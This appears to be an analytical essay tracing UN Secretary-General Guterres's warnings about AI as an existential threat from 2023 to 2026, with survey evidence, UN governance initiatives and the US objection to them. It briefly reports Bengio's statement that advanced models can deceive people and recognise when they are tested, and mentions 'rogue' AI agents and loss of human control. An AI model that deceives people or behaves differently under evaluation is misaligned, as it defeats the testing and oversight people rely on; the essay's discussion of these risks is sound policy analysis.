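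Guterres had responded to this objection in June 2023, right after passing on the scientists' warning. He said generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage that digital technology was already doing by spreading hate and lies online. When a reporter raised the nuclear comparison, he repeated the point and added that people were being killed and losing their privacy now. He thought the world had to deal with both kinds of danger at once. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection that audiences and institutions cannot pay attention to both.

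Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether audiences can. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, with 3,000 Americans, took place on 1 February 2024, two weeks after the Davos speech. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

They assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the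 impact would be.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the objection were right, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. The changes from the control group were as follows:

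| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Only the fall in perceived impact supports the objection, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold after correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group of that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

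This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a speech at Davos, because the participants were members of the public reading headlines, whereas Guterres was speaking to ministers and executives who decide what to fund and regulate. People filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, but a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Guterres also mixed the two kinds of danger in one passage, and none of the groups read a mixture like that.

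Press coverage of his own remarks offers a little evidence on agendas. Guterres called the June 2023 briefing to present proposals on online hate and disinformation, but Massoud led with the comparison to nuclear war, presented it as Guterres's own view and left online hate for later in the article. Guterres had warned about that distraction the same day. At Davos, he used the word "existential" himself, but most of the reports put his accusation about profits in the headline. This may be because he had mentioned nuclear war and a monster in June but used no comparably vivid image at Davos.

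## How the warning and the UN's response changed, 2024 to 2026

When Guterres returned to Davos on 22 January 2025, he no longer hedged his warning with the phrase "serious, even existential". In *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum*, he recalled the Cold War threat of nuclear annihilation and said that nuclear weapons were "no longer alone". He added the climate crisis and "the ungoverned expansion of Artificial Intelligence", which threatened to "upend life as we know it".

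In June 2023 he had credited the comparison with nuclear war to scientists. Now he made it himself, but he did not describe a danger as severe. He listed deception, disrupted labour markets, lost trust in institutions, "chilling effects on the battlefield" and deeper inequality. These are serious harms, but none would end humanity or its future, and he didn't mention losing control of AI. He had once warned that AI could become a monster nobody could control, but in this speech he used the monster image for the world's addiction to fossil fuels.

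He also left out his accusation against AI companies. He criticised the fossil fuel industry and the banks and businesses that were retreating from their climate commitments, but his only comment on the AI industry was that the UN was working with it.

### From two threats to three

Guterres's list of grave threats varied. A week before Davos 2025, he told the General Assembly that conflict, inequality, the climate crisis and "out-of-control technology" could "at worst, upend our very existence", according to a news report reposted on the forum group.lt. At a press conference on 16 September 2026, he named three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He had already listed inequality in 2025, but now he called it existential outright.

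Guterres devoted nearly half of his prepared remarks that day to AI, according to UN News' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). AI had been a small part of his Davos speech in 2024.

Adding inequality makes the word "existential" less informative, because inequality does not by itself threaten human survival. If the word covers inequality, a listener can learn little more from Guterres's use of it for AI than that he thinks the danger is very grave.

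In *UN Secretary-General's General Assembly Remarks on Priorities for 2026*, Guterres explained how AI and inequality were connected. He said that the richest one percent held 43 percent of the world's financial assets and that the 500 richest people had added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in the previous year. He gave AI as an example of what such wealth could control, and said it was too consequential to leave to a few companies.

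He developed this into the main theme of his last General Assembly address, on 22 September 2026. *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (Lederer, 2026) reports that he again named the three existential threats and said that power was at the heart of them. *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines* (Louis, 2026) quotes him describing an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and wealthy people. He added that humans were also handing power to machines, with "Artificial Intelligence agents going rogue" and autonomous weapons already in military use.

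The concentration of power in a few companies and the loss of human control over AI are separate problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Spreading the technology to more countries and firms can help with the first, but spreading the most capable systems creates more places where humans could lose control of them. Guterres wanted both wider access and tighter safeguards, which is consistent as long as the safeguards arrive with the access, but he did not say what should happen if they don't.

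### "Runaway" AI and loss of control

According to one report, Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), Guterres went further at the September press conference and listed "the loss of control over artificial intelligence" among the existential threats. That would have brought him close to the strict meaning of "existential threat".

Guterres probably did not say "loss of control", which looks like a loose rendering of "runaway". Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, only paraphrases him. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes the sentence with the phrase "runaway artificial intelligence", which also appears in the UN News report. Sputnik's article also names the Anthropic researcher who had just resigned over AI risk as Jacob Steinhardt, whereas Reuters named him as Jacob Coxon.

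Guterres had used "runaway" more clearly that July. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, a speech in Geneva, he said that AI was "advancing at runaway speed", too fast for even its builders to keep up. He said AI had reached a billion people in two years, while the internet had taken fifteen.

He did talk about control in that speech, without using the word "existential". He said that AI systems were writing code, acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight. "Some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed," he said, and he thought this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines live together. The strict definitions require irreversible loss, so this passage supports calling AI an existential threat better than anything he said at Davos in either year. It is still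 a warning rather than an argument, because he did not explain how people would lose control or why they could not regain it.

By then he could draw on a UN source, the Scientific Panel, which had warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through misuse, as UN News' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two chairs, told the Geneva meeting that tests had shown the most advanced models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. Bengio had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, from which Guterres first took the existential warning, so the two sources overlap. But the Panel's warning carries more weight than one scientist's signature because the Panel has forty members.

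### Where AI and climate change meet

At Davos in 2024, Guterres paired AI with climate change because the world was failing to govern either. By 2026 he was also treating AI as a burden on the environment. In June he launched an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, asking every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to commit to running all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

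He told the Geneva meeting that data centres already used more electricity than most countries and could use more than all but five by 2030. He said they could also use enough water that year to meet the needs of the 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. He gave no source for these figures, and the water comparison depends heavily on how much water each person is assumed to need.

The initiative is voluntary, and Guterres said that only a few companies had taken first steps. Disclosure may be its more useful half. A company can buy renewable power for its data centres from existing wind farms and leave other customers to use more electricity from gas, which would do little for the climate. Outsiders can tell whether this is happening only if companies publish detailed figures.

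In November he told the Security Council that the demand for minerals, energy and water was already inflaming tensions within and between countries. He continued to say that AI could also help with climate change, for instance by making countries more resilient to it, but he did not try to work out whether the help would outweigh the burden.

### What became of the 2024 requests

At Davos in 2024, Guterres asked for frameworks to manage AI's risks, wider access to AI for developing countries and a central convening role for the UN. Four later initiatives addressed these requests.

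| Initiative | Dates | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body | Began work in October 2023, final report in September 2024 | Advised on options for governing AI | Create the institutions it proposed |
| Global Digital Compact | Adopted in September 2024 | Records political commitments by UN member states | Impose legal duties on states or companies |
| Scientific Panel | Agreed in August 2025, first report in July 2026 | Assesses research on AI for all governments | Inspect companies or prescribe policy |
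| Global Dialogue | First session in July 2026, second due in May 2027 | Brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together | Make binding rules |

The Advisory Body had 39 members, including technology executives, government officials and academics. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony were all represented, and James Manyika of Google was one of its two chairs. Guterres was taking advice from the industry while accusing some of its companies of disregarding human rights. He had practical reasons to include the companies, since they knew the most about the systems, but they also stood to gain from mild rules.

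The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training and skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office within the UN. It did not recommend an international agency with powers of inspection, although it said governments might need a stronger institution if the risks grew. Guterres had himself stopped promoting an agency by the autumn of 2023, so the influence of the body's company members may not explain why the report didn't recommend one.

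Member states adopted the Compact a few days after the report came out. At Davos in 2025, Guterres called it "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI", which is accurate if "agreement" means a shared political commitment. In the Compact, governments promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue and to help developing countries build their own capacity, but they did not agree to limit any kind of AI.

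The Panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres presented the Panel on 1 July 2026 as the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind. It is meant to give every country the same evidence on AI, as the IPCC does on climate. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which makes the IPCC slow but also makes its findings hard for governments to disown. The AI panel can probably work faster, but a government that dislikes its conclusions can more easily ignore them.

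The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It gave the UN the convening role Guterres had wanted and gave countries without an AI industry a place to speak. It deals only with civilian AI. Guterres pointed out the weakness of this limit in his opening speech, saying the same models and chips had already moved onto the battlefield.

Progress on access has been slower. More than twenty countries had by then nominated centres for a network to share AI skills, but Guterres was still preparing his recommendations for the fund. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public spending on AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. Later that month he said the next task was to turn the commitments into practical support, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

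### The American objection

The United States accepted the Compact under President Biden, but under President Trump it turned against the UN's role in AI. At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, Guterres warned that AI without guard rails could be used as a weapon, for example in cyberattacks that disrupt critical infrastructure within minutes, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the same meeting that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that a prosperous future with AI depended on the independence and sovereignty of nations rather than bureaucratic management.

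In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's forty experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that governing AI was not for the UN to dictate. The margin shows how isolated the United States was, though about seventy countries did not vote.

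There is a reasonable case for the American position. Agreement among 193 governments is slow, and Guterres himself doubted in 2023 that binding rules could keep up with AI. Some of those governments use AI to censor and repress their own people, a danger the United States raised at the Council's first AI debate that year. American companies also build many of the leading models, so the United States would bear much of the burden of rules that other countries voted for.

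However, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can control anything, so "centralised control" is the wrong description of them. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what they might lead to. Scientific assessments of the climate did lead to treaties, so a government that wants no global rules on AI has a reason to oppose the first step towards them.

The dispute intensified in September 2026. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and leaders of some of the largest AI companies had called for slower development. On 14 September, Trump played these concerns down, arguing that the United States already had guard rails to regulate and prosecute AI companies and that China would benefit from the doubt being cast on AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*).

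The first reason is partly right, because a government can prosecute a company that breaks existing law. But prosecution usually follows the harm, which is little help if the harm is catastrophic. American law also does not stop people elsewhere from building a dangerous system. The point about China is stronger. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up, and the world might be no safer.

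### Guterres's answer on pauses

Guterres replied two days after Trump spoke. He said that the world could not ignore concerns raised by people "on the front lines" of AI development, and that protecting citizens from AI was a government's first responsibility. But he did not endorse a pause either. He said that voluntary pauses that were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, and that anyone who wanted AI to slow down when the risks became too great needed "more than good intentions".

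Guterres aimed this answer as much at the executives who wanted a slowdown as at Trump. He also accepted much of Trump's argument about China. Both thought one country slowing down alone would achieve little, which Trump took as a reason to carry on and Guterres as a reason to coordinate.

Coordination requires a way to check that everyone is keeping to the agreement, and Guterres did not propose one. He had pointed out in 2023 how hard AI tools are to trace. Inspectors might be able to monitor the large data centres where companies train the most capable models, because these are easier to find than software. But none of the UN's new bodies has inspectors, and most governments with such data centres would be reluctant to let inspectors in.

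Guterres suggested that the countries at the frontier of AI begin by setting up contacts, exchanging information and agreeing on some common guard rails, to avoid a race that could end in "a gigantic disaster". In his General Assembly address a week later, he asked those countries to cooperate on testing and urged all leaders to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026).

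The Trump administration supported some forms of coordination. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. After the two presidents met that week, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for such incidents, Axios reported. These resemble the Cold War hotlines that Guterres had praised at Davos in 2024. Two rivals can set them up much faster than the whole UN can, but other countries have no say in them. On the day of the address, an American official said that Trump would speak about preventing the UN and other "globalist institutions" from infringing on American sovereignty, according to the Associated Press' *'Your power isn't so super'* (2026).

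### What he still wanted in November 2026

On 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop a mechanism for limiting the risks of AI within the next year, according to iefimerida's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a report on a Greek news site. He set out what he wanted at the Security Council the next day, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports:

- common baselines for frontier systems, meaning minimum standards for the most capable AI
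- common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks demand
- a multilateral framework for managing risk, with credible and independent oversight
- accountability for the companies that build the systems

He had made most of these requests in Geneva in July or in New York in September. They are more specific than the ones he made at Davos in 2024, when he asked companies to help design a model of governance. Common evaluation methods would be a sensible first step, because governments cannot agree on how much risk to accept if they measure it differently. But he did not say who would set the baselines, who would carry out the oversight or what would happen to a company that failed.

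To explain accountability, Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which had earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Regulators in those industries can usually keep an aircraft, a drug or a reactor out of use until its makers show that it is safe. The comparison therefore implies controls much stronger than the Panel and the Dialogue, and stronger than the framework he was asking for.

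Guterres's oldest demand, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, had made the least progress. In 2023 he had asked countries to finish negotiating the ban by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still urging them to begin. He also told the Council that linking AI to the command of nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe", and that only humans should decide whether to use them.
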